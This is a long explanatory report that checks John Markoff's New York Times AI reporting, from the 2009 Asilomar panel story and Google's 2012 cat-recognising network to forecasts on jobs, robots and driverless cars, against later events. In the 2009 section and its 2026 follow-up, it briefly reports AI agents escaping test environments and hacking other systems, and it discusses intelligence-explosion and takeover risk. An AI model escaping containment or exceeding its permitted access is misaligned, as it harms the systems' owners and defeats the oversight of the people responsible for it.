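# John Markoff's AI reporting and forecasts, judged against later events

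## Markoff's career and his 2009 story on the Asilomar meeting

John Markoff is an American journalist who covered computing, and later science, for The New York Times from 1988 to 2016. His stories introduced many general readers to driverless cars, deep learning and the idea that machines might become dangerously intelligent. He grew up in Palo Alto, California, and began writing about Silicon Valley in 1977 for Pacific News Service, a small alternative syndicate. According to the Shorenstein Center's *John Markoff*, an oral-history interview with a career summary, he then worked for the trade weekly InfoWorld, Byte magazine and The San Francisco Examiner before joining the Times in March 1988.

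In December 1993, Markoff wrote an early newspaper account of the World Wide Web, describing Mosaic, the first popular web browser, as "a map to the buried treasures of the Information Age" (Markoff, 1993). Many newspapers at the time saw America Online and its rivals as the future of online journalism, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2011). Markoff moved from the business desk to the science desk in 2009 and retired in December 2016.

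At his farewell, according to Talking Biz News, Markoff said people would probably remember him for believing that blogging would be "the CB radio of the 21st century". (CB radio, a short-range two-way radio, was a craze of the 1970s that faded.) He was harder on himself than his original words require, since they expressed a doubt rather than a prediction. Poynter's *Is blogging anything more than 21st century CB radio?* quotes him as saying in an interview that "it's not clear yet whether blogging is anything more than CB radio". The words "21st century" appear there only in the headline.

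### How to score a reporter

Markoff is responsible for the accuracy of forecasts he makes in his own voice. When he attributes a forecast to someone he interviewed, or to researchers in general, the source is responsible for its accuracy, and Markoff is responsible for choosing the source and quoting fairly. The 1993 story consists largely of these reported forecasts. Tony Rutkowski, an executive at the telephone company Sprint, correctly told him that "a new Madison Avenue kind of industry" would grow up around online advertising, and Rutkowski deserves most of the credit for that forecast.

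A story's framing, which is what its headline, opening, examples and order suggest, is harder to assess than its individual facts. It can mislead even when every sentence is accurate. A fair test is whether people and documents supported the framing at the time. A story that misrepresented the situation when it ran is still inaccurate, even if later events make it look wise.

Headlines call for extra care because editors usually write them. Markoff told the Shorenstein Center that a headline writer attached the name "Star Wars" to a piece of his about missile defense, and that the name stuck. (The dates fit badly: President Reagan announced the program in 1983, and the Center's summary has Markoff leaving Pacific News Service in 1981.)

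This report gives each forecast one of four verdicts: held up, failed, too vague to score, or not yet due. Each verdict applies to the printed wording rather than to how people remember it. Markoff's remark about blogging, as he first made it, is too vague to score.

### The panel and the idea behind it

The first big test of Markoff's AI reporting is *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, which he published in The New York Times on July 25, 2009. The article covered a study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then the society's president, had commissioned the study in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

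IJCAI's conference program *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists 25 participants in three subgroups. One dealt with concerns, control and guidelines, another with the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and the third with ethics and law. The participants conferred by email and phone for some months, met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, and presented their findings publicly in Pasadena on July 15.

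Part of their brief was to respond to an idea from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularized a related term, the singularity, for the supposed moment when machines pass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Good's argument gives a reason to expect a loop of improvement but little indication of how fast it would run. It could be slow if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

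Markoff retold this history in his story. He had learned it from his interview with Horvitz, according to a comment he left on *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), a blog post that quotes Good's passage.

### What the story suggested and what it conceded

Markoff's story opens with a robot that can open doors and recharge itself, "computer viruses that no one can stop", and Predator drones that "come close to a machine that can kill autonomously". The caption under the robot's photograph reads "Servant now, master later?" In the next paragraph, he describes the computer scientists as "impressed and alarmed" and as debating "limits on research that might lead to loss of human control".

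Later passages in The New York Times story contradict much of this. The scientists agreed that "we are a long way from Hal", the computer that takes over the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences". Horvitz compares enthusiasm for the singularity to the religious idea of the Rapture, which suggests he does not fear being outsmarted by machines. The only named person who finds smarter-than-human machines unnerving is William Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who was not on the panel.

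Markoff's story quotes Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who attended the meeting. Mitchell said he arrived thinking that Joy and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were "far off in their predictions", and that the meeting made him want to speak out. He particularly wanted to speak out about "the vast amounts of data collected about our personal lives", so his remarks don't show that he had come to accept Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions.

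Editors probably chose the headline and the caption, and editing can change a story's tone considerably. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald ran the piece under a headline about "oversmart robots", dropped the opening paragraph with the drones, and called Joy's vision "plausible and dangerous" where the Times had "plausible and unnerving". But "impressed and alarmed" appears in the body of both versions, under Markoff's byline in the Times, so the editors' choice of headline explains only part of the framing.

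### What the panel's chairs wrote

Within weeks, the chairs published their own account, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). It recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup on control suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", which is hard to reconcile with alarm.

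Panelists still wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely it was. But the interim report contains no proposal to limit research. The nearest basis for Markoff's phrase about "limits" is the panel's official charge, which AAAI still displays and which mentions "guidelines for guiding research" and policies to constrain autonomous systems. Horvitz also gave Markoff the idea that some work might belong in a high-security laboratory. Even so, limits were a good deal less prominent in the panel's findings than in the story's second paragraph.

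Markoff could not have read the interim report, which came out in August, but he could have known its general conclusions. Campbell (2009) drew on the July briefing for *Smart machines*, a New Scientist piece published two days after Markoff's, and reported that most panelists were skeptical of a runaway intelligence explosion in the foreseeable future. The panelists all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, and their estimates of when it would arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Campbell also opened with an invasion of intelligent machines, so the Times was not the only publication tempted to start that way.

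The two accounts also differ over why the group met at Asilomar. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, after halting some of their own experiments. Markoff wrote that the AI group "purposefully evoked" that meeting, and he interviewed its organizer, Paul Berg. Horvitz and Selman acknowledged the symbolism but wrote that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". Markoff was right about the allusion, but he left out that the biologists had faced a fast-moving emergency, while AI researchers openly found their field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

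Markoff also made his own forecast in the story, writing that the meeting "could be pivotal to the future of the field". The word "could" makes this too vague to score. The meeting did have one lasting result. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced a Stanford University program to it. The program is to assess AI and its effects every five years for a century, which is nothing like the safety rules that came out of the 1975 Asilomar meeting.

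The New York Times story dates the meeting to February 25, a Wednesday. This looks like an error, since AAAI and Horvitz's page, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, both give February 21–22, and Campbell also describes a weekend. According to the story, a report was due "later this year". The interim report came out that year, but the full one seems never to have appeared. A 2012 reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* still describes it as not yet issued, and in 2026 AAAI's page has only the chairs' report and a set of slides.

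### The case for the story

Only some contemporary critics complained that Markoff had gone too far. The blogger who quoted Good, signing as JGF, found the panel's charge more ambitious than the article had led him to expect, because the charge referred explicitly to machines surpassing human intelligence. By contrast, the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) wrote in *The Singularity* that the front-page article "read a bit like a bad science fiction story". Fortnow believed that people think in ways computers never can, and that no singularity would ever come.

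The same post contains the best evidence that the panel was less united than its summary suggested. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on pace and control, told Fortnow that a singularity could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful. Later would come an "AI chain reaction", with a computer repeatedly improving itself. The first milestone has clearly been reached. McAllester's view was something close to the one the headline attributed to scientists in general, even though his own subgroup recorded "overall skepticism". One panelist's view does not justify the headline, but it shows that the phrase "overall skepticism" left out a real disagreement.

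Outsiders also objected to the reassurance. Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, expected machines much more intelligent than people within the lifetimes of children already born. He accepted that people might keep control of the machines, but he feared who those people would be, since the machines would serve their owners. He foresaw mass unemployment, invasions of privacy and dictators with robot armies.

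In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that researchers in 2009 had felt "no high urgency for immediate action" and had regarded warnings from outside the field as too alarmist. By the time of the slides, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He attributed the change mainly to machine perception, which had finally begun to work. Researchers had spent decades building planning and reasoning methods that assumed some other system would interpret sights and sounds, and such systems now existed. Much of the credit went to neural networks, programs of many simple connected units that learn from data. Selman noted that the field had not predicted this advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks before it came.

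That admission weakens the 2009 report more than any outside criticism. The panel was reassured partly by the field's slow pace, but its members had no special insight into when that pace would change. Their other reason, according to Campbell, was that no project existed that could lead to self-improving systems. The absence of such a project in 2009 did not refute Good's argument.

Sebastian Thrun, a roboticist who had served on the panel, told the Times in December 2014 that "A.I. is taking over", as quoted in the blog post *Microsoft Executive to Fund Study to Examine Effects of Artificial Intelligence!*. But Grosz and Stone (2018), who had also been panelists, still classed general-purpose AI as science fiction in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*.

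### The specific worries

The story's middle paragraphs have aged much better than its top. They list particular dangers, which later sections of the chairs' report largely share. (Markoff also mentions threats to jobs, among them self-driving cars.)

One concern in Markoff's 2009 story on the Asilomar meeting was that criminals would use synthetic speech to pass as human beings. This has since happened. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were impersonating senior US officials with AI-generated voice messages. That July The Washington Post reported that someone had used the same method to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contact three foreign ministers.

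Another worry was that AI would mine personal information from smartphones. Horvitz and Selman, who described a similar danger, wrote that to their knowledge no one had yet tried it. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic described a criminal who had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organizations and to analyze the stolen financial records when setting ransoms. The case falls short of the virus in Campbell's article, which studies a phone's owner and then impersonates that person with little human help. The data also came from institutions rather than phones, but the general worry about AI mining personal information held up.

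The researchers agreed that robots able to kill autonomously "are either already here or will be soon". The claim held up, and such weapons arguably already existed when Markoff wrote. Israel's Harpy, a drone on sale since the 1990s, searches for radar signals and dives on their source without an operator picking the individual target. Newer systems do the same with other kinds of targets. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, described how Ukrainian drones use AI to fly the last stretch to a target without an operator steering them. A person has usually chosen the target in those cases, so people still disagree about what counts as autonomous.

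Markoff was gentlest about simulated empathy, ending his story with a system of Horvitz's that asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother said that her child had diarrhea, the face on the screen answered, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A physician told Horvitz this was a great idea, adding, "I have no time for that." The meeting's chairs were more uneasy in their report, and asked what follows when systems "appear to care and nurture" without having any such feelings. By 2026 courts were hearing versions of that question. Futurism reported that Character.AI, a service that lets people talk with artificial companions, declared bankruptcy in October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. The lawsuits do not establish what caused the deaths, but the researchers were right to identify simulated feeling as a subject that would matter, years before most people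 had spoken to a chatbot.

### The headline in 2026

Near the top of his 2009 story, Markoff reported that the weekend meeting at Asilomar had discussed limits on research. By 2026 such limits had become concrete proposals. On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out possible legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". The legislation would let the government block risky training and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

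That last clause is aimed at Good's loop. In 2009 the panel could say that no projects existed that might lead to self-improving systems, but Amodei wants a law to slow them down. Horvitz's high-security laboratory no longer sounds fanciful either. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

Warnings about AI have also become more severe. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. No member of the 2009 panel is on record giving such a stark warning.

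"Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" is a fair headline for 2026, provided that "scientists" means a large and prominent group and not the whole profession. The signatories chose themselves, and not all of them are scientists. Amodei himself opposes a general pause, and Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The headline was still inaccurate in 2009, because most of the people it described thought otherwise at the time. Markoff deserves credit for putting the intelligence explosion on the front page of the Times when most of the experts he was writing about considered it a distraction.

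The underlying forecasts cannot be judged yet. The shortest estimate for human-level AI that Campbell reported from the panel was 20 years, which ends in 2029. McAllester's "couple of decades" ends around the same time, and Christiano's three-year warning also ends in 2029.

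## The 2012 story on Google's cat-recognizing network

Markoff's *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat?* (2012) introduced many general readers to the advance in machine perception that Bart Selman credited with changing researchers' minds. Markoff reported that Google researchers had connected 16,000 processors into a neural network, given it 10 million images from YouTube videos, and found that it "taught itself to recognize cats". The New York Times put the story online on June 25 and printed it on page B1 the next day.

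Cats were a secondary part of the research. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) mainly wanted to know whether a program could learn to detect human faces from unlabelled pictures.

### How the network learned

Each unit in a neural network takes in numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable connection strength (a weight), and passes on a result. Training changes the weights in small steps until the program does better at some measurable task. In supervised learning, people supply the right answer for every example, such as the label "cat" on a picture. Unsupervised learning has no labels, so the designers need a task defined by the pictures alone.

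Le and colleagues trained their network to reconstruct each image from a set of features it had computed from that image. Such a program is called an autoencoder. This one has nine layers, made by repeating three steps, filtering, pooling and normalization, three times. Each unit in a filtering layer responds to some pattern in a small patch of the image, 18 by 18 pixels in the lowest layer. A pooling layer combines neighboring responses, so that a pattern still registers when it shifts slightly. A normalization layer then adjusts each response relative to those around it. Higher layers work on the output of lower ones, so they can respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

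Training tries to make the following quantity small, added up over all the pictures:

$$\lVert W_2W_1^{T}x-x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j\sqrt{\epsilon+H_j(W_1^{T}x)^2}$$

$x$ is a picture, or the output of the stage below. The weights $W_1$ turn it into features and the weights $W_2$ turn the features back into a picture, so the first term measures the error in the rebuilt version. The second term penalizes active features, which the fixed weights $H_j$ pool into groups. $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\lambda$, which the team set at 0.1, controls the trade-off between the two terms. The network scores best when it rebuilds each picture accurately from a few active features.

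That makes it likely to develop a feature for anything that appears often. A Google employee described the face feature as "a compact way for the network to reconstruct its inputs" in *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, an Educating Silicon blog post from the week of the announcement.

The team trained the network for three days on 10 million images, each a single frame from a different YouTube video. The network had a billion weights, about a hundred times as many as other large networks of the time, and was too big for one machine. The team split each copy across 169 machines and ran five copies at once on different portions of the data, while central servers synchronized the weights.

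This procedure does not identify which unit, if any, responds to cats, so the researchers did use labels to find out. They took 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures, recorded how strongly each unit responded to each one, and tried 20 cut-off values per unit. The best unit sorted 74.8% of the pictures correctly (one of the paper's tables has 74.6%). Answering "no cat" every time would score 64.8%, the share of pictures without cats. Choosing the best of many units inflates the score, but not by much here, because in the same search through an untrained network, the best unit scored 66.0%.

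The best face unit scored higher, at 81.7%. When Le and colleagues retrained the network without the pictures that had detectable faces, the score fell to 72.5%, which is good evidence that the network had learned about faces from those pictures.

### Checking the story against the paper

The "16,000 computers" in the headline were actually 1,000 machines with 16 processor cores each. Markoff wrote "computer processors" in the text, which is loose but defensible, so the headline writer may have made the mistake.

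Other phrases make the network sound more independent than it was. Markoff wrote that the researchers turned their processors "loose on the Internet" and that the processors "looked for cats". But the researchers had assembled a fixed set of frames beforehand, and the network's training objective did not involve cats. He also wrote that "the Google brain" assembled a dreamlike image of a cat. The researchers produced that image by searching numerically for the input that would most strongly activate the cat unit. He gave no accuracy figure for the cat unit, which was 74.8% accurate, so readers could easily have thought it much more reliable than it was.

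Markoff's main number came from a different test. He reported that the system had done far better than any earlier one by "roughly doubling" its accuracy on a list of 20,000 kinds of object. The test used a version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with about 22,000 categories. Accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.8%, a relative improvement of 70%. "Roughly doubling" is a generous description of that gain, and it obscures how low the accuracy remained, with more than five in six pictures still classified wrongly.

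The larger problem is that the network needed labelled pictures to achieve this. Le and colleagues first trained the network on unlabelled YouTube and ImageNet pictures, a step known as unsupervised pretraining. They then added a classifier for each category and used millions of labelled pictures to adjust first the classifiers and then the entire network. As a control, they trained a network of the same design from random weights, using only labelled pictures.

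| Accuracy on ImageNet | About 10,000 categories | About 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Google's network, labels alone | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Google's network, pretraining and then labels | 19.2% | 15.8% |

On the test in Markoff's story, accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points. Training on labels alone accounts for 4.3 of those points, and unsupervised pretraining added the other 2.2, about a third of the gain.

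The smaller test better supports Markoff's emphasis on learning without labels. On that test, the network trained on labels alone missed the old record, and pretraining took it past the record. But pretraining helped less on the test with more labelled pictures (14 million in the whole collection, against 9 million). Two tests with different categories can't establish a trend, though events later that year were consistent with one.

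Markoff wrote that in Google's research "the machine was given no help in identifying features". That is true of the unit that responded to cats, but not of the network's record result on ImageNet. He described both results in one paragraph, so readers could conclude that the network had set the record by teaching itself.

### Where the brain language came from

Markoff's opening sentence describes the project as "a simulation of the human brain", and people at Google described it similarly. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* (2012), project leaders Jeff Dean and Andrew Ng invited readers of the company's blog to think of the network as a very small "newborn brain" watching YouTube for a week. Their post is dated a day after Markoff's story, so he is unlikely to have copied it, but it shows that he didn't invent the comparison. The research paper also compares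 the network to the brain. Le and colleagues took inspiration from the "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person or kind of thing, and suggested that a baby might learn to group faces without guidance.

Still, Dean and Ng wrote that such networks "loosely simulate" how the brain learns, and that there is no accepted way to compare the two. Markoff's first sentence lacks the word "loosely". Google's later retelling is worse than his. X, the company's experimental laboratory, states on its *Brain* page that the team fed the network "images of cats", which would have defeated the purpose of the experiment. The page also says the project "successfully demonstrated" a parallel with the brain, whereas Markoff had written only that the network "appeared to" mirror biologists' theories.

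Ng also told Markoff that comparing the program's numbers to the brain's synapses (the connections between nerve cells) was "a loose and frankly awful analogy". Company spokesmen rarely criticize their own publicity so bluntly, and Markoff deserves credit for printing the remark.

Markoff quoted the researchers' statement that the human visual cortex is a million times larger than their network. He quoted it correctly, but the number is doubtful. *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, draws on the same study the researchers cited and gives about 150 trillion synapses for the entire neocortex, which includes the visual cortex. Even the entire neocortex therefore has only about 150,000 times as many synapses as the network's billion connections.

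In the story's boldest forecast, David Bader, a computing specialist at Georgia Tech, told Markoff that computers might reach "the scale of modeling the full human visual cortex" by 2020. If only the number of connections counts, the forecast came true within five months. Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) reported in *10^14* that IBM had simulated 137 trillion synapses on a supercomputer, running 1,542 times slower than real time. They stressed that the simulation was not a biologically realistic brain.

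Realism has taken much longer. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, constrained by brain scans. Even this program regenerates its synapses by a fixed rule as it runs, rather than copying the wiring of an actual brain. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain modelling, models of a human hemisphere with layered columns of cortex have millions of neurons and billions of synapses. If Bader meant a network that learns to see, as Google's did, nobody had trained one with trillions of connections by 2020. His reported forecast is too vague to score, because "scale" and "modeling" allow all of these readings.

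### Labels win, and then lose their monopoly

The breakthrough that convinced most computer-vision researchers came that autumn, from a network trained with labels. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the annual ImageNet contest with a neural network now known as AlexNet. It had 60 million weights, about a seventeenth of the number in Google's network, and learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The contest allowed five guesses per picture among 1,000 categories. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

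Those percentages are errors on an easier test, so they can't be compared with Google's 15.8% accuracy. But the Toronto team also tested a slightly enlarged AlexNet on the version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories. It got 32.6% right with a single guess, compared with 19.2% for Google's network. The Toronto researchers used no unsupervised pretraining, although they expected it to help.

Ten years later, the judges of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, unanimously gave the AlexNet paper their Test of Time award, according to Synced's *NeurIPS 2022 announces its outstanding main track papers outstanding dataset benchmark papers* (2022). The same year, the cat paper received an honorable mention from ICML, the conference where Le and colleagues had presented it, according to ICML's *Test of Time Award* (2022).

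The hardware in Markoff's headline became outdated even faster. Within a year, Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated the cat experiment on three machines with four GPUs each (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). Their network had 1.8 billion weights, and its best cat unit scored 73.0% on a similar test.

Then they tried a network of 11.2 billion weights on 16 machines, and it did worse. The best cat unit fell to 69.4%, and the face and body units also declined. Coates and colleagues wrote that networks of this size might need new algorithms. The comparison isn't a clean test of size, because they kept the set at 10 million pictures and had not tuned every setting for the new design. Even so, it bears on what Ng, a co-author, had told Markoff the year before. Ng said it would be fantastic if running current algorithms on a larger scale were enough, but his gut feeling was that "we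 still don't quite have the right algorithm yet".

Ng's reported forecast held up. The sparse autoencoder did not become the basis of later AI. Learning without human labels returned, but with a different task and network design. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and the text itself supplies the right answer, a method researchers now usually call self-supervised learning. Most such models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, 175 times as many as the cat network, and learned from about 300 billion word fragments. After this training, developers usually refine a model with examples and ratings from people. Le and colleagues had followed the same order for their ImageNet record, training on unlabelled data before adding human guidance.

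Markoff phrased his own forecast as a finding. He wrote that the research gave new evidence that existing algorithms "improve greatly" when they have a lot more data to learn from. The paper only modestly supported "greatly", since adding millions of unlabelled pictures raised accuracy by two or three points. The forecast held up, though. AlexNet refined a design from the 1980s, and it succeeded because its makers had far more labelled pictures and faster chips. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the errors of language models fall in a regular, predictable way as the models, their training data and the computing power grow together.

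### The November story

Markoff returned to the subject on November 23 with a front-page article, *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (2012), which covered work well beyond Google's. He described a Swiss program that identified 99.46% of the German traffic signs in a contest, where the best of 32 people got 99.22%. He reported a Microsoft demonstration in China that turned a lecturer's English into spoken Mandarin, using speech recognition with 30% fewer errors than before. He also recalled the field's earlier bouts of "misplaced enthusiasm" and the collapse of AI companies in the 1980s.

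This time Markoff reported the ImageNet result correctly, as 15.8% accuracy and a 70% improvement, and called the accuracy low. But in his own text he now described the 16,000 processors as "16,000 computers." He also wrote that the cluster had trained "itself" to recognize the 20,000 kinds of object, although the team had needed labels for that result. This made the June story's confusion explicit.

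Markoff's strangest omission is AlexNet, the network that had won the ImageNet contest for Hinton's group the month before. He wrote about Hinton's students at length, but for winning a contest run by the drug company Merck to find promising molecules. The Merck win was a reasonable choice, since the students had little data and no specialist knowledge of how the molecules bind to their targets, though it influenced later work far less than AlexNet did.

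Markoff made one forecast in his own voice that is specific enough to check: better facial recognition was "likely to make surveillance technology cheaper and more commonplace". The forecast held up. By 2020 a small company, Clearview AI, was selling American police forces a tool that searched billions of photographs from the web for a matching face.

Markoff ended the story with Hinton, who said of deep learning that "you just need to keep making it bigger and faster". This doesn't necessarily contradict Ng's gut feeling, because Hinton was speaking about the whole approach and Ng about the algorithms of 2012. The 11-billion-weight network shows that "just" was too strong, but Hinton's reported forecast also held up, with help from better designs.

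### The right development, for half the right reason

Markoff chose his subject well in June 2012, months before the ImageNet contest made deep learning hard for specialists to ignore. He correctly attributed the advance partly to the falling cost of computing and the arrival of giant data centers, though by 2015 he was arguing that hardware progress had paused. The Google employee who blogged about the paper similarly concluded that computing power had become the main limit on machine learning, but warned that a lot of work on algorithms remained.

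The story's other explanation, which readers were more likely to remember, was that the machine had learned on its own. This accounted for the smaller part of the ImageNet record and was a poor guide to the next few years of computer vision. Learning from unlabelled data did later become central to language models. Markoff took his emphasis from the researchers themselves. Ng has since said that his group was right about scale but wrong, for that time, about unsupervised learning.

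## His forecasts on jobs, robots and the pace of AI, 2010 to 2016

While reporting on neural networks, Markoff also wrote about what machines might do to drivers, lawyers and factory workers. In the early stories he mostly passed on other people's forecasts. From 2015 he made more of his own, mostly predicting that change would be slow.

### Google's cars, 2010

Markoff broke the news of Google's driverless cars in October 2010. Seven test cars had driven 1,000 miles without human intervention and more than 140,000 with occasional human control, according to The New York Times' *Google Cars Drive Themselves, in Traffic* (2010). On a half-hour demonstration drive, the engineer Chris Urmson took over twice, once when a cyclist ran a red light and once when a car ahead began backing into a parking space.

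Markoff himself wrote that driverless cars were "years from mass production", a safe forecast that proved correct. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, first offered driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, in Phoenix.

The bolder forecasts came from engineers, who argued that robot drivers would save lives, could double road capacity and would allow lighter cars. The first forecast has held up so far. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries. The other two forecasts cannot be judged yet, because they depend on automated cars making up much of the traffic.

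In a passage about the enthusiasm of Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, *Google Cars Drive Themselves, in Traffic* also mentions the "farther-off prospect" of cars with nobody at the wheel, which people would summon electronically and share. That accurately describes a Waymo ride. The passage also suggests that sharing would reduce the number of cars and the need for parking, but nobody has yet shown that it does either.

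### Lawyers, 2011

In March 2011 Markoff wrote about "discovery", the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant documents, under the headline "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". Mike Lynch, the founder of the software company Autonomy, told him that law would "likely employ fewer, not more, people". Lynch estimated that one lawyer could now do work that once required 500, and that newer software could halve the head count again (quoted in Recht, 2011, *Lawyers Face Displacement By Computers At Fraction Of Cost*).

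Lynch's company sold this kind of software. Markoff's example points to a much smaller saving. In 1978 television studios paid $2.2 million to examine six million documents, which Recht converts to $7.4 million in 2011 money, or about $1.23 a document. In 2011 a firm helped analyze 1.5 million documents for under $100,000, or less than 7 cents each. The cost per document fell 18-fold, which is impressive but far less than 500-fold.

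Lynch's reported forecast failed. The American Bar Association counted about 1.22 million active lawyers in 2011 and 1.32 million in 2024. The number of paralegals, who did much of the document work, also grew. Census figures in an article reproduced by ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology site, show more than 50,000 additional paralegal and support jobs since 2000. These jobs were added even though software in one study found 95% of the relevant documents and people found only 51%. Lynch gave no date, so employment in law could still fall, but that would be because of language models rather than the software he was describing.

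The linguist Mark Liberman suggested a reason in Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011). Cheaper discovery might make lawsuits better value and so "radically increase the volume of lawsuits". He also blamed the recession, more than software, for young lawyers' trouble finding work. Practicing lawyers expected the work to change rather than disappear. One litigator said in ABA Journal's *Still Searching* that the software would mean fewer people but not "the end of human review".

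Markoff had also covered this side of the argument. He quoted the economist David Autor, who saw "no reason to think that technology creates unemployment" but doubted that it always leads to better jobs. The same story contains one of the best forecasts he ever reported. Tom Mitchell, the Carnegie Mellon professor who had been at Asilomar, said that over the next ten years computers would go from not understanding language to understanding "quite a bit" about it. OpenAI released GPT-3 nine years later, within that period.

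### Factory robots, 2012 and 2013

Markoff wrote with more conviction about factories. For *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (2012), he visited a Philips plant in the Netherlands where 128 robot arms assembled electric shavers with about a tenth as many workers as a sister plant in China. "This is the future," he wrote. That forecast is too vague to score. Factories did buy many more robots, but hundreds of thousands of people still assemble phones by hand.

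The reported forecasts in the same story are easier to check:

- Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, planned to install more than a million robots "within a few years". This failed. Press reports in 2016 put the number of its own robots at about 40,000.
- Frans van Houten, the chief executive of Philips, expected Chinese manufacturers to adopt robots too. This held up. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics.
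- Engineers at a start-up called Industrial Perception were confident that their robot would soon unload one box per second, against one every six seconds for a person. By 2015, according to Markoff, it had reached one every four seconds and the hope was for one every two.

The story also documents the loss of 106 jobs, about a fifth of the work force, to an automated storage system at a Kroger warehouse in Arizona. But U.S. warehouse employment more than doubled in the following decade, because people began ordering so much online. Markoff correctly described what the machines did to particular workplaces, but readers could easily have drawn a conclusion about total employment that didn't follow.

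In January 2013 he reported a forecast by the robot makers' federation that the industry would directly and indirectly create 1.9 to 3.5 million jobs by 2020. The forecast is too vague to score because it counts jobs created indirectly. He also reported that the federation expected 1.6 million robots "to be produced each year by 2015", which looks like a mistake. Manufacturers sold about 250,000 industrial robots in 2015, and 1.6 million was roughly the total number in use. History of Information's *Technological Unemployment* reprints much of the article.

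### Why he stopped expecting mass unemployment

Markoff changed his mind and has been open about it. "I had my hair on fire for a long time," he told Todd Bishop of the technology site GeekWire in 2015, "saying okay, jobpocalypse, it's real, it's happening." He traced his alarm to his own reporting on white-collar automation, including his stories on paralegals.

Markoff began to change his mind over dinner with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had won the Nobel prize in economics. Markoff was predicting that robots would cause social disruption in China. In a later interview on a company blog (Fortin, *Perspectives of an AI Legend*), he recalls having been "a complete believer" in "massive dislocation of the workforce and perhaps revolution". Kahneman replied that China was ageing and its workforce would shrink, so the robots would come "just in time".

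Another of Markoff's reasons was that Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* came out in 1995, just before a decade of strong growth in the American economy. Markoff also disputed the claim, made in several books, that the photo-sharing company Instagram, with 13 programmers, had destroyed Kodak, with 140,000 workers. He pointed out that Kodak's rival Fuji had survived the same change, and that Instagram depended on an internet that had created millions of jobs.

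Kahneman's argument works only for countries that are short of workers. When an audience member at the GeekWire interview asked where new jobs would come from in countries with growing populations, Markoff answered, "I don't have a good answer." He also had no confident new forecast to replace his old one. He told Bishop that after reading the economists, he had concluded that "nobody has a clue".

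Kahneman's reported forecast has held up for Chinese factories, where robots multiplied as the working-age population fell. It is less convincing for China as a whole, since official youth unemployment passed 20% in 2023. People still do almost all care of the elderly, the other job that Markoff hoped robots would do.

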